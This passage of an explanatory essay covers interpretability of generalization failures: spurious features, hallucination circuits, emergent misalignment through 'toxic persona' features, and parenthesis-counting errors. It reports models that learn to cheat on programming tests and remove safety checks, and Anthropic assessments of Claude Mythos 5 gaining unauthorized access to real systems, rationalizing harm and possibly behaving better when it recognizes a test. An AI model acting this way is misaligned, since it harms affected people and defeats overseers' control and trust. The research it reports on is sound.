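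The guarantee requires that the correct rule itself be k-sparse and belong to the permitted class, and that the training examples be independent draws. Most importantly, the features used by either the correct rule or the learned one must occur in the same combinations, with the same frequencies, in training and in testing. All other features may change in any way, because whether the two rules disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. If those features keep their distribution, the rate of disagreement stays the same.

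It would not be enough for a network to use the features of the correct rule, because it could use others as well. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a network that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. It could learn the intended rule, or one that labels the animals correctly when the pixel is red and swaps the labels when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, but the second is always wrong when the pixel is yellow. Limiting the network to one feature excludes the second rule, which depends on both the pixel and the animal. The same reasoning excludes the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "grue", which means green until some future date and blue from then on, since a rule about grue depends on both the date and the object.

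Goodman replied to such arguments that "green" looks complicated to someone who starts from "grue". Whether a rule is sparse therefore depends on which features we treat as basic, much as the size test for a local cause depends on which parts we choose. Aaronson and colleagues reduce this dependence with a second version of the theorem, which covers rules that depend on a few directions in the input space, whichever axes we use to describe that space.

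The theorem shows why simplicity was no protection in the case of the biographies. If we treat gender and profession as two features of the input, a rule that uses only gender is exactly as sparse as one that uses only profession. With equal numbers of professors and nurses, each feature also has the same frequencies in both data sets, but their combinations differ because male nurses make up a quarter of the test set and never occur in training. A more general form of the theorem allows some mismatch. If every combination of relevant features that is common in testing occurs at least r times as often in training as in testing, dividing by r in the formula gives a sufficient number of examples. Here r is zero, so no amount of biased data would help.

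Aaronson and colleagues' experiment with census records shows a milder version of the problem. They trained models on 81,451 Californians to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, tested them on 58,797 Texans, and used a penalty to control how many of 711 columns of data the models used. Accuracy in Texas was 81.7% with about 8 columns, peaked at 86.8% with about 101, and fell to 77.3% with about 702, although accuracy on held-out Californians stayed near 87.6%. The models with more columns had begun to use ones whose frequencies differed more between the states. The researchers point out that this is only an association, because they measured the shift in each column separately and the theorem concerns combinations of columns.

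### Why one feature wins

The theorem leaves open which of two equally simple rules a network will learn. Experiments from 2026 addressed this with 37 features of text, such as whether a passage is in Spanish or English, or contains code or only prose. Each experiment paired two of them. A classifier might learn to separate Spanish code from English prose, and the test was then how it labelled Spanish prose and English code. The researchers ran 1,326 such contests on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, and found that one number per feature explained most of the results:

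preference for A over B ≈ strength of A − strength of B

The preference is the classifier's average log-odds of following A on the two new kinds of passage. Strengths fitted to all the other pairs, much like chess ratings, were used to predict which member of a left-out pair the classifier preferred. The predictions were right 92.4% of the time when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model and 96.5% of the time when they trained only a probe.

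For probes, a little algebra explains most of this. Suppose feature A shifts a passage's activations by a or −a, and feature B shifts them by b or −b. The two training classes are then centred on a + b and −(a + b), so a simple probe points along a + b. A new passage with A but without B lies at a − b, and its score is

(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe relies on whichever feature moves the activations further, whether or not that feature is relevant. The classifier in the SHIFT experiment was also linear, so it may have relied on gender simply because gender moved Pythia's activations further. This account fits fine-tuning less well, because fine-tuning picked up some features, such as a random string inserted once, far more readily than one would expect from their effect on the activations.

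Language and obvious changes of spelling were among the strongest features, while lying, sycophancy and harmful advice were among the weakest. A classifier trained on emotional falsehoods and unemotional truths labelled a flat-toned passage as true, though it attributed the tides to clockwork engines under the Atlantic. Adding examples of one missing combination, labelled by the intended feature, corrected the classifier's labels for the other missing combination in 69% of pairs, but it generally failed when one feature was much stronger than the other.

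A feature's strength sometimes depends on how it is paired with another feature in the training data. The fine-tuned model learned mood when the confident passages were happy and the hedged ones sad, but it learned confidence when the pairing was reversed. When two features had nearly equal strength, about 40% of fine-tuning runs gave almost every passage the same label and so used neither feature. The experimenter, who had an AI system run most of the work, estimated about an 80% chance that the overall account is right.

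### Familiar names and invented answers

A language model that hasn't learned a fact may decline to answer or make up an answer, which people usually call a hallucination. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, Claude 3.5 Haiku apologizes and replies that it can find no record of him. Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in any user-assistant conversation switch this group on, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names increase the group's activity. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the group, and the model answers "Basketball".

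This arrangement can go wrong when the model recognizes a name but lacks the particular fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. It declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study. Several of the "known" features from the Jordan prompt were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and suppressed the "can't answer" group.

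The interventions mostly support this account. Strengthening the "known" features made the model assign Batkin a seemingly random sport and invent an answer about Batson. Suppressing them on the Jordan prompt sometimes made the model express uncertainty. Suppressing them strongly on the Karpathy prompt eventually made it refuse to answer, which is the most relevant result because it removed an actual failure. But activating the "unfamiliar name" features did not make the model decline to answer about Jordan, and most interventions needed strengths far above the features' natural levels. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they had found only part of the mechanism. The Karpathy result also comes from a single prompt, and the method gives satisfying results on only about a quarter of prompts.

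Evidence from other models supports the link between familiarity and refusal. Ferrando and colleagues had already found features for known and unknown entities in Gemma 2 and shown that they affect whether it refuses. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) asked Gemma-4-12B about names in Polish while adding varying amounts of a single "familiarity" direction to one layer. Steering towards unfamiliarity raised refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering towards familiarity lowered refusals about unknown names from 73% to zero.

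A model can have an accurate familiarity signal and still not act on it. An earlier paper by Brzezinka, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), studied a family of Polish models that wrote fluent biographies of athletes who do not exist. A probe on the smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, separated famous from made-up names almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.99. Yet the family produced only two refusals, both from its largest model. The fault here is that the signal isn't connected to the decision to decline.

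Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, looked for a feature behind the invented answers themselves and did not find one. In Qwen3-1.7B, pushing the activations along a single direction turned most invented answers into the opening words of a refusal. But only about a third continued as real refusals, and forcing the model to begin with those words worked equally well. The opposite push turned most refusals into invented answers but left correct answers intact, so the direction controls how a reply begins and has little to do with which facts the model has stored. Kazei suggests that Qwen attempts an answer by default and invents one when the fact is missing. If so, part of the cause is that a feature that should have stopped the answer was never active, and ablating the active features one by one would not reveal this.

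Familiarity also leaves much of the variation in invented answers unexplained. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) asked models about made-up subjects and found that they invented answers more often for relations that are more linear, meaning that roughly the same linear calculation leads from any subject to its answer. Such a calculation yields something plausible even for a subject that is new to the model. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether models choosing between scientists favour the more famous one. They made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous, and the error rate for one setting of Claude fell from 34.19% to 17.40%. The paper attributes the errors to associations between particular people and particular fields, awards or institutions. Such an association may have produced Claude's answer about Karpathy,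 since he works on deep learning and the paper it named is on the same subject. The familiarity of his name would then explain why Claude answered at all, and the association would explain why it named that paper.

### A broken feature or a bad use of a sound one

Some of these networks fail even though the features they rely on work correctly. The gender features in Pythia detected gendered language in the test biographies just as they had in training, but the classifier wrongly used them to decide profession. It also had the features it needed, since it reached 88.5% without any retraining once the others were turned off. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* uses a related check, retraining only a network's last layer to measure how much the network represents about the intended features. The network that recognizes fish by the fingers holding them also misuses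 a feature that works correctly.

The distinction affects what to repair. SHIFT could delete the gender features because the classifier only had to predict profession. A general language model needs those features to choose pronouns, so it would be better to cut the connection between them and the prediction of profession. In the Polish models, the repair would add a connection.

Claude's "known answer" features are harder to classify. They were accurate about Karpathy if they represent a familiar name, but wrong if they represent an available answer. The second reading fits their role better, because they suppress refusals, which is appropriate only when the model has the answer. On that reading, they were faulty on this prompt. But they were activated by features that had correctly identified Karpathy, so one layer earlier the fault is again in how accurate features were used. The same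 will be true of most features that respond to the wrong thing, since a feature beyond the first layer is calculated from earlier ones. A failure of this kind can have a local cause even if every feature involved is accurate, provided that the connections between features count among the network's parts.

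## Misbehaviour that spreads after fine-tuning

The profession classifier learned one wrong lesson from the biased biographies and failed where that lesson mattered. A language model can learn a wrong lesson in one subject and then misbehave in many others. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training the finished model further on a small set of examples of code with security flaws. It then began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They named this emergent misalignment.

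Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that many other kinds of bad data have the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user requests in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each request a correct answer, a subtly wrong answer and an obviously wrong answer. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set of answers. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the original model suggested freelance work and selling valuables. A copy fine-tuned on wrong advice about car maintenance listed robbing a bank first.

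Wang and colleagues asked each copy of the model 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used another model to count the answers that showed malice or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects led to misalignment across the questions, while training on correct answers did not. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training, and in a reasoning model trained only with a numerical reward for bad answers. Because such a reward carries little information, they suspect that the model already had a representation of broad misalignment that training could easily strengthen.

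This only loosely fits the definition of a generalization failure, because the fine-tuned model already behaves badly on its training questions. It was trained to do that, so the failure is that the behaviour spreads far beyond those questions. The behaviour doesn't always spread. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. Models usually mastered the narrow task before becoming misaligned, so stopping training early avoided the misalignment in most cases and kept over 90% of task performance.

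### Comparing a model before and after

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by comparing GPT-4o's features before and after fine-tuning. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the base model, using ordinary pre-training text, because they expected the features that govern generalization to form at that stage. They then ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 questions and calculated, for each feature i,

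change in feature i = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

They ranked the features by this change, averaged over nine misaligned models, and kept the 1,000 that had increased most.

A feature can become more active without affecting the answers, so the researchers next tested the features' effects by steering. They added each of the 1,000 directions in turn to the original model's activations and kept the 40 that produced the most misalignment. For each of these, they looked for the greatest steering strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent. This gave a final list of ten features that could make the original model misbehave. Subtracting the same directions from the fine-tuned models' activations reduced their misalignment. The researchers worked out what each feature represents only after these tests, by reading the texts that activate it.

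The feature with the strongest effect had only the tenth-largest increase. In pre-training text it responds most to quotations from morally questionable characters. In conversations it responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training, and most strongly to those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Its peak activation distinguished these role-playing jailbreaks from ordinary requests with a score of 0.96 and from other jailbreaks with a score of 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing. Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature and found that strengthening it made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, including one that responds to long passages of satirical bad advice.

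Their explanation is that the model learned in pre-training to imitate many characters, some of them malicious. A character who gives bad advice makes the answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, so training strengthens that character, and the model also takes on the character's other behaviour. After training on bad answers, the reasoning model sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning, which fits this account.

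Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of misbehaviour, and no single feature reproduced any of these mixtures. Strengthening the toxic persona made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, while strengthening one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), subtracting the toxic persona removed almost all misalignment after training on insecure code but not after training on bad legal information.

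### Detection and repair

The increase in the toxic persona feature's activation separated the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones without error, but Wang and colleagues had used nine of the misaligned models to find the feature, which weakens this evidence. A better test used mixtures of good and bad data. The feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the examples were bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose only when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

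The toxic persona feature also signalled misbehaviour that the 44 questions missed after a different kind of training. A copy of GPT-4o that learned to cheat on programming tests scored 0% on the questions, but the feature was more active in it than in a matched copy that had not learned to cheat. In further tests, the cheating copy was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks.

All this depended on questions that brought out the misbehaviour, and a developer may not know what to ask. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm features were also in the first hundred, so someone reading the top of the list could have noticed them. The researchers do not know how well the steering step would work without the questions.

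One clear exception was GPT-4o fine-tuned on answers written by people, which sometimes gave misaligned answers even when the training answers were good. These models were also incoherent, and their toxic persona feature was not very active. Wang and colleagues think this is probably a separate effect. If so, a model can give bad answers after fine-tuning for reasons other than its persona features.

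A few hundred correct examples were enough to restore good behaviour. About 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of the insecure-code model to 0.1%, a single ambiguous answer. Correct health advice worked almost as well, reducing the score to 0.5%. But the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code, and its toxic persona feature did not return to its original level. The health advice seems to have suppressed the wider misbehaviour more than it suppressed the insecure coding the model had first learned.

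*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives reason for caution about such fast repairs. In its experiments, too, a few good examples at first seemed to remove the misalignment almost immediately, and the effect appeared to last. Much of this depended on a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could again cycle repeatedly between misalignment and repair. If the good and bad answers for GPT-4o also differed in length, that may partly explain how quickly it was repaired.

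### From features that differ to features that contribute

The comparison method can miss the most important causes, because the features that change most may not be the ones that produce the bad answers. It also requires two closely related models, only one of which misbehaves. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) removed both limitations in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* by looking at one model and asking which features contributed to a particular bad answer.

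They sampled a bad answer and an acceptable one to the same prompt. Let L be the model's loss on an answer, which is higher when the model considers the answer less probable. If a feature supported the answer, fixing it at its average should raise L. Like SHIFT, the method estimates this change from a slope:

contribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation vector at one position in the prompt, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of L, the rate at which L changes as a changes. The first factor is large if moving a along d would make the answer more probable. The second is large if the feature is unusually active on this prompt. A feature therefore gets no credit if it is inactive or irrelevant to the answer.

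Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged the result over the positions in the prompt, then subtracted the acceptable answer's figure from the bad answer's. Both answers follow the same prompt, so only the first factor differs between them. The estimate is poor when the slope changes a lot between the actual activation and the average.

They tried the method on a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers, and on a model that sometimes agreed with users' beliefs when it should not have, using 148 pairs. For each, they compared the hundred features with the highest contributions with the hundred that differed most between that model and a well-behaved one. More of the high-contribution features could steer a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

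The same feature came first in both cases. It responds to emotionally charged political argument and promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", so they called it the "provocative" feature. Strengthening it in a well-behaved model increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable agreement by 40%, more than any other feature they tested. The cause may therefore be less specific than a malicious character. A feature that makes language more extreme could turn a mild endorsement into flattery and a careless suggestion into a dangerous one. The earlier comparison had put the toxic persona first, so which feature is identified as the controlling one depends partly on the method and the model.

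### The same kinds of features in open models

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) partly replicated the OpenAI results on two much smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The researchers measured how fine-tuning on bad medical advice shifted each model's average activations just before the start of an answer. They selected the 200 sparse-autoencoder features, out of 131,072, whose directions best matched the shift, and narrowed these to ten per model through steering and inspection. One of Llama's features is active when a prompt tells the model to play an evil character, and one of Qwen's is active on fictional villains such as Sauron.

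Ablating the ten features in a single layer made misaligned answers much rarer in both models and left the answers coherent, but some misalignment remained. The features were fairly stable across three fine-tuning runs with different random seeds. All ten of Llama's features were among the 200 most changed in every run, as were five of Qwen's ten. Nine of Qwen's ten were among the 200 most changed in at least two runs.

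Fine-tuning on good medical advice strengthened many of the same features, though usually less than bad advice did. The researchers found this confusing and tentatively suggested that the original chat model strongly suppresses these features and that any fine-tuning weakens the suppression a little. One of the discoverers of emergent misalignment commented that fine-tuning on a narrow task may make a model worse in general, including at knowing how an assistant should behave. The same commenter added that, in the original experiments, fine-tuning on secure code had also produced some misalignment, at a very low rate.

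The finding doesn't refute the persona account, because the ablations show that the features affect behaviour. But a more active persona feature is not enough to diagnose misalignment. A researcher also has to know how much fine-tuning on harmless data in the same subject would have increased the feature's activity. Wang and colleagues made this comparison, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) builds it into a benchmark by pairing every harmful fine-tuning set with a matched harmless one.

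The features researchers find may also merely describe a model that is already misaligned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by identifying a small set of persona directions before any misaligned version of the model exists and comparing their effects with those of random directions. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues steered single features in four open models. This produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned ones to nearly normal behaviour. They also searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

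There is less evidence below the level of features. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five highest-ranked attention-head locations recur in every fine-tuned model it examines. It separately tests whether heads in the same location affect behaviour and whether they perform the same function, since a shared location would not establish either.

### Why a narrow lesson strengthens a broad feature

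Wang and colleagues tested their explanation by adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o without changing its weights. This lowered the loss on every set of wrong advice and raised it on almost every set of correct advice. Strengthening the feature is therefore a direct way to reduce the loss when training on wrong advice.

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that the harmful feature may instead increase as a side effect of superposition, because its direction overlaps with that of the feature being trained. Suppose that fine-tuning on insecure code shifts an activation by an amount α along the direction for insecure code. Another feature j then changes by

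change in feature j ≈ α · (dⱼ · d_insecure)

When both directions have length 1, the product in brackets is the cosine of the angle between them. If they are perpendicular, feature j doesn't change. If the cosine is 0.2, feature j receives a fifth of the push, whether or not it helps with the training examples.

To test this, they found the features most associated with insecure code, secure code and toxic text in five models, and measured how close the code features were to the nearest toxic ones. They also counted the misaligned answers the models gave after fine-tuning on each kind of code. Before fine-tuning, none of the models gave any misaligned answers.

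| Model | Cosine with toxic features: secure code | Cosine with toxic features: insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

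In every model, the features for insecure code are closer to the toxic features than those for secure code are. Among the three Gemma models, misalignment falls as the cosine similarity falls. This pattern does not hold across model families, since Llama has the highest cosine similarity but fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss. The results for secure code are a bigger problem for the account. Secure code produced 56 misaligned answers in the smallest Gemma model and none in the largest, although its features are about equally far from the toxic ones in both, so something other than closeness must explain the difference.

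Minegishi and colleagues also used closeness to filter training data. From a mixture of secure and insecure code, they removed the half of the examples nearest to the toxic features and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. Misaligned answers fell by 34.5%, from 87 to 57. Removing a random half left 84, and removing the half that a language model judged most toxic left 59, so the filter worked much better than random removal but hardly better than the language model's judgment. Secure code alone produced 56 misaligned answers, so the filter may have worked mostly by removing insecure examples, which would help on any account of emergent misalignment. Minegishi and colleagues describe their evidence as primarily correlational, because they have not moved features closer together or further apart to see whether misalignment follows.

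The two explanations are compatible, and the loss experiment on GPT-4o doesn't distinguish between them. Overlap is symmetric, so adding the toxic persona direction also slightly strengthens any nearby feature for bad advice, which could be why the loss fell. A clearer test would add only the part of the toxic persona direction that is perpendicular to the features for bad advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still describes the breadth of the generalization as an open question.

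### A sound feature that is too active

The persona features easily pass the size test for a local cause, since only ten features, or even one, out of 2.1 million are involved. They are less selective. Subtracting the toxic persona feature reduces misalignment, but OpenAI calls this kind of steering a "blunt instrument" because it can make answers incoherent or cut them short. A selective repair would also have to preserve the model's ability to write a villain's dialogue, which is presumably part of the feature's ordinary use.

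The mediation formula can be applied to the route test, with A as the fine-tuning instead of the change of input and M as the state of the persona features. Steering the original model then estimates the second term, the harm that the new state of the features does on its own. That harm was large, which is strong evidence for a local cause, although Wang and colleagues chose the steering strengths by how coherent the answers stayed and did not match them to the increase that fine-tuning produces. The misalignment that remained in Llama and Qwen after ablation roughly corresponds to the first term, the harm that fine-tuning does without these features, so part of the failure takes another route. The account passes the prediction test fairly well, because the toxic persona feature gave early warning with data mixtures and a form of cheating that were not used to discover it.

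The toxic persona feature may still represent malicious characters correctly, in which case its only fault is being active when a user asks for ways to make money. Earlier parts of the network activate it, as they do Claude's "known answer" features, and Wang and colleagues say it is unclear how fine-tuning leads to this activation. The responsible change in the weights can be very small. They cite experiments in which Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by adding a rank-one update to a single weight matrix. Such an update responds to one direction in the matrix's input and adds one direction to its output. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far more weights, so finding the ones that matter would be harder.

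A full explanation therefore has to include the training. The network gives malicious answers because these features are active, and they are active because of the training examples. Someone who inspected only the finished network could discover that the features cause the answers but would have to infer why the features are active.

### Incidents without a clear internal cause

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case. They knew what the misbehaviour was, could reproduce it at will, and had copies of the model from before and after a short period of training. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) deals with a harder case. In four incidents, Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. In the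 most worrying incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was biased in how it read the evidence about whether its surroundings were real. When separate copies of the model saw the system outputs from the incident one at a time, they judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly reached that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Replaying parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to write that they might be, but did not significantly change what it did. It mostly stopped only when told unambiguously that it was on the live internet.

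Anthropic then looked for differences between the model's words and its internal state, using two tools that translate activations into language. The first compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" registered at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, and 8.2% in a matched control. The second, a natural language autoencoder, writes a short description of an activation. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning called the environment simulated, the descriptions indicated that it was real.

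The researchers also questioned the model at various points in the incident. Among 2,430 answers in which it denied doing harm, 103 showed stable signs of rationalization in the autoencoder's descriptions. But these descriptions can be made up, and a phrase like "building a justification for continuing" may only describe what the answer openly does. Anthropic considers the internal evidence inconclusive by itself, but weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Anthropic's system card for the same model is less cautious. It cites interpretability analyses as indicating that the model is aware its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them.

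Even a clear reading would not have settled the route test, since both tools read activations without changing them. The experiments that did show causes changed the model's input text. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of its task's limits came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Its own recent actions evidently helped keep it going, but Anthropic did not trace this to particular features.

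Anthropic found no single root cause in the model's training either. Milder forms of biased reasoning occurred during training but did not become more common as it went on. Adding more exercises in respecting limits did reduce the problem. On a scale from 1 (best) to 10, the median severity was 4 for the released model and 2 for a version with more of these exercises. Anthropic now thinks that leaving such exercises out of the released model's training was a mistake. It also suggests that models may tend to assume they are in a simulation because so many of their training tasks are simulated. If so, the assumption resembles the gender rule in the biographies, which was reliable in training but not afterwards.

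Another incident occurred during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In August, the institute's researchers were still unsure when the model had understood it was acting in the real world, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

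By October, both organizations had found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or awareness of being tested. Interventions on the models' internals might help settle this. If the newer models behave well only because they represent the situation as a test, suppressing that representation should bring the misbehaviour back.

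## Correct components outweighed by unreliable ones

GPT-4o misbehaved because the persona features were too active. A network can also fail without any one feature or component standing out. All components add to the same output scores, so many components that support a wrong answer can outweigh one that supports the right answer.

Suppose one attention head correctly adds 2.0 to the score of the right token, while five unreliable heads each add 0.6 to the same wrong token. The wrong token gets 3.0 in total and wins by 1.0. Multiplying the correct head's output by 1.6 raises its contribution to 3.2, so the right token wins by 0.2. This change corrects the network's answer without adding new information to the network.

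Ablating the unreliable heads one at a time would not reveal the problem, because the other four still add 2.4 to the wrong token, which is more than 2.0. A researcher has to remove two heads before the answer changes. Shapley values, however, would attribute the error equally to all five.

### Closing parentheses

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in a task that looks trivial, closing the parentheses in a line of code. After "print(str(str(819", for example, a model has to write three closing parentheses. They tested seven models with between 124 million and 7 billion weights. Each model has single tokens for one, two, three and four closing parentheses, so there are four sub-tasks, each with a different correct token. For every sub-task, they generated 350 prompts for analysis, 150 for tuning and 150 for testing, all from one template with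 different three-digit numbers.

All seven models were right at least 99% of the time with one or two parentheses. With three or four, some failed completely.

| Model | Three parentheses | Four parentheses | Attention heads | Heads accurate on one sub-task only | Heads accurate on several |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% | 144 | 11 | 1 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% | 384 | 10 | 2 |
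| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% | 720 | 18 | 4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% | 1,200 | 38 | 4 |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% | 1,024 | 18 | 2 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% | 1,024 | 27 | 7 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% | 1,024 | 23 | 4 |

The researchers scored each head or neuron by unembedding its output at the last position of the prompt on its own, as if it were the whole residual stream. The component was right on that prompt if the correct token's logit was at least as high as those of the other three closing tokens. In the table, "accurate" means right on at least 70% of a sub-task's prompts. A head can be accurate on one sub-task without tracking parentheses, because a head that always favours four closing parentheses is right whenever four are needed. Rai and colleagues therefore count a mechanism as sound only if it is accurate on more than one sub-task.

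In CodeLlama-7b, head 0 of layer 30 was right almost 100% of the time on all four sub-tasks, while the full model averaged 96%. The head's task was easier, though, because it only had to rank four tokens, while the model had to choose from its whole vocabulary. The gap was larger in GPT-2 XL, where one head was accurate with one, two and three parentheses, but the full model was never right with three.

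### Noisy promotion

Rai and colleagues also checked which tokens each component promotes, counting a token as promoted if the component scores it at least half as high as its highest-scoring token. Some components had high recall, meaning they usually promoted the right token when it was needed, but none had high precision, because they also promoted that token when it was wrong. The researchers call this noisy promotion. The model's answer depends on the sum of many such contributions, so it is right only if the correct token has the highest total.

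Neurons have little choice about this. A feed-forward neuron's contribution to the score of token t is

contribution = m · (v · uₜ)

where v is the neuron's fixed output direction, uₜ is the direction that the unembedding assigns to t, and m is the neuron's activation on the current input. Changing m rescales all the contributions together, and changing its sign reverses their order. The neuron therefore has only two rankings of the tokens available, so it can single out the right one in at most two sub-tasks.

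When its coefficient m is positive, neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama raises the scores for three and four parentheses and lowers the score for one. A negative m reverses these effects. When the prompt needs one parenthesis, m averages −1.04, so the neuron raises the score for the correct answer. When the prompt needs four, m averages 1.29, which raises the score for four but also the score for three, so other components have to separate the two.

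### Strengthening the reliable heads

RASTEER, the repair by Rai and colleagues, ranks heads by the number of sub-tasks on which they are accurate, then by a combination of precision and recall. It multiplies the outputs of the highest-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2, using the same heads for every prompt. Strengthening five heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% on the three-parenthesis sub-task, and strengthening ten did the same on the four-parenthesis one. Strengthening sixty heads brought every model to about 100% on every sub-task, except GPT-2 Small on four parentheses. Strengthening neurons improved accuracy much less.

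The change did little harm elsewhere. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, CodeLlama solved one problem fewer with 20 heads strengthened, Pythia one more and Llama2 nine more. Strengthening up to 60 heads lowered the scores of CodeLlama and Pythia by 1 to 1.5%.

The researchers also ranked heads separately for simple arithmetic and strengthened the top 30. Pythia's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 34.7% on multiplication, the largest gain, and from 19.9% to 34.8% on division. Llama3-8b, a more capable model, gained at most six percentage points on any operation. GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction, perhaps because it had no reliable mechanism for them to strengthen.

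This repair passes the size test, and the HumanEval results suggest that it is fairly selective, but it is weaker evidence about the cause of the error. The test prompts came from the same template as the prompts used for the ranking, so they hardly test prediction. RASTEER also leaves the unreliable components unchanged, so its success doesn't identify which of them produced the error. Finally, different repairs can work equally well. In Pythia, two sets of four heads with no head in common each raised accuracy on four parentheses to about 100%.

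The scoring also covers only direct contributions to the output, so a late head that copies an earlier layer's miscount will look unreliable even though the mistake began elsewhere. Rai and colleagues reason correctly that every computation must eventually reach the output through such contributions, but heads that make no direct contribution can still matter a great deal. When the researchers strengthened ten good heads in GPT-2 Medium, the model got four parentheses right about 100% of the time. When they also strengthened five heads that act at earlier positions in the prompt, accuracy fell to 4%. They had identified those five as important for the task through activation patching, so the extra strength probably disrupted later components that depend on them.

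Adding up the components' contributions doesn't explain everything, even in this simple task. Strengthening the accurate heads in GPT-2 Small failed to fix its errors with four parentheses, and the researchers could not find out why. The model has about as many of these heads as GPT-2 Medium, with similar precision and recall. The researchers acknowledge that an additive account may leave out components that suppress noise. The counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues describe could also cancel part of any increase in a head's output.

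### Retraining only the last layer

Image classifiers had shown a similar pattern three years earlier. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied networks that sort pictures of birds into waterbirds and landbirds. In the Waterbirds training set, 95% of the birds appear on a matching background of water or land. A network trained on these pictures was 73.8% accurate on the combination of bird and background it classified worst. When the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its accuracy was 93.7% on the type of bird it classified worst. The same change raised the accuracy of a network trained only on matching backgrounds from 38.4% to 94%.

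So the networks had learned to recognize the birds, but the background could outweigh the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a network's score for a whole picture was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, similar to the sum over heads in the invented example.

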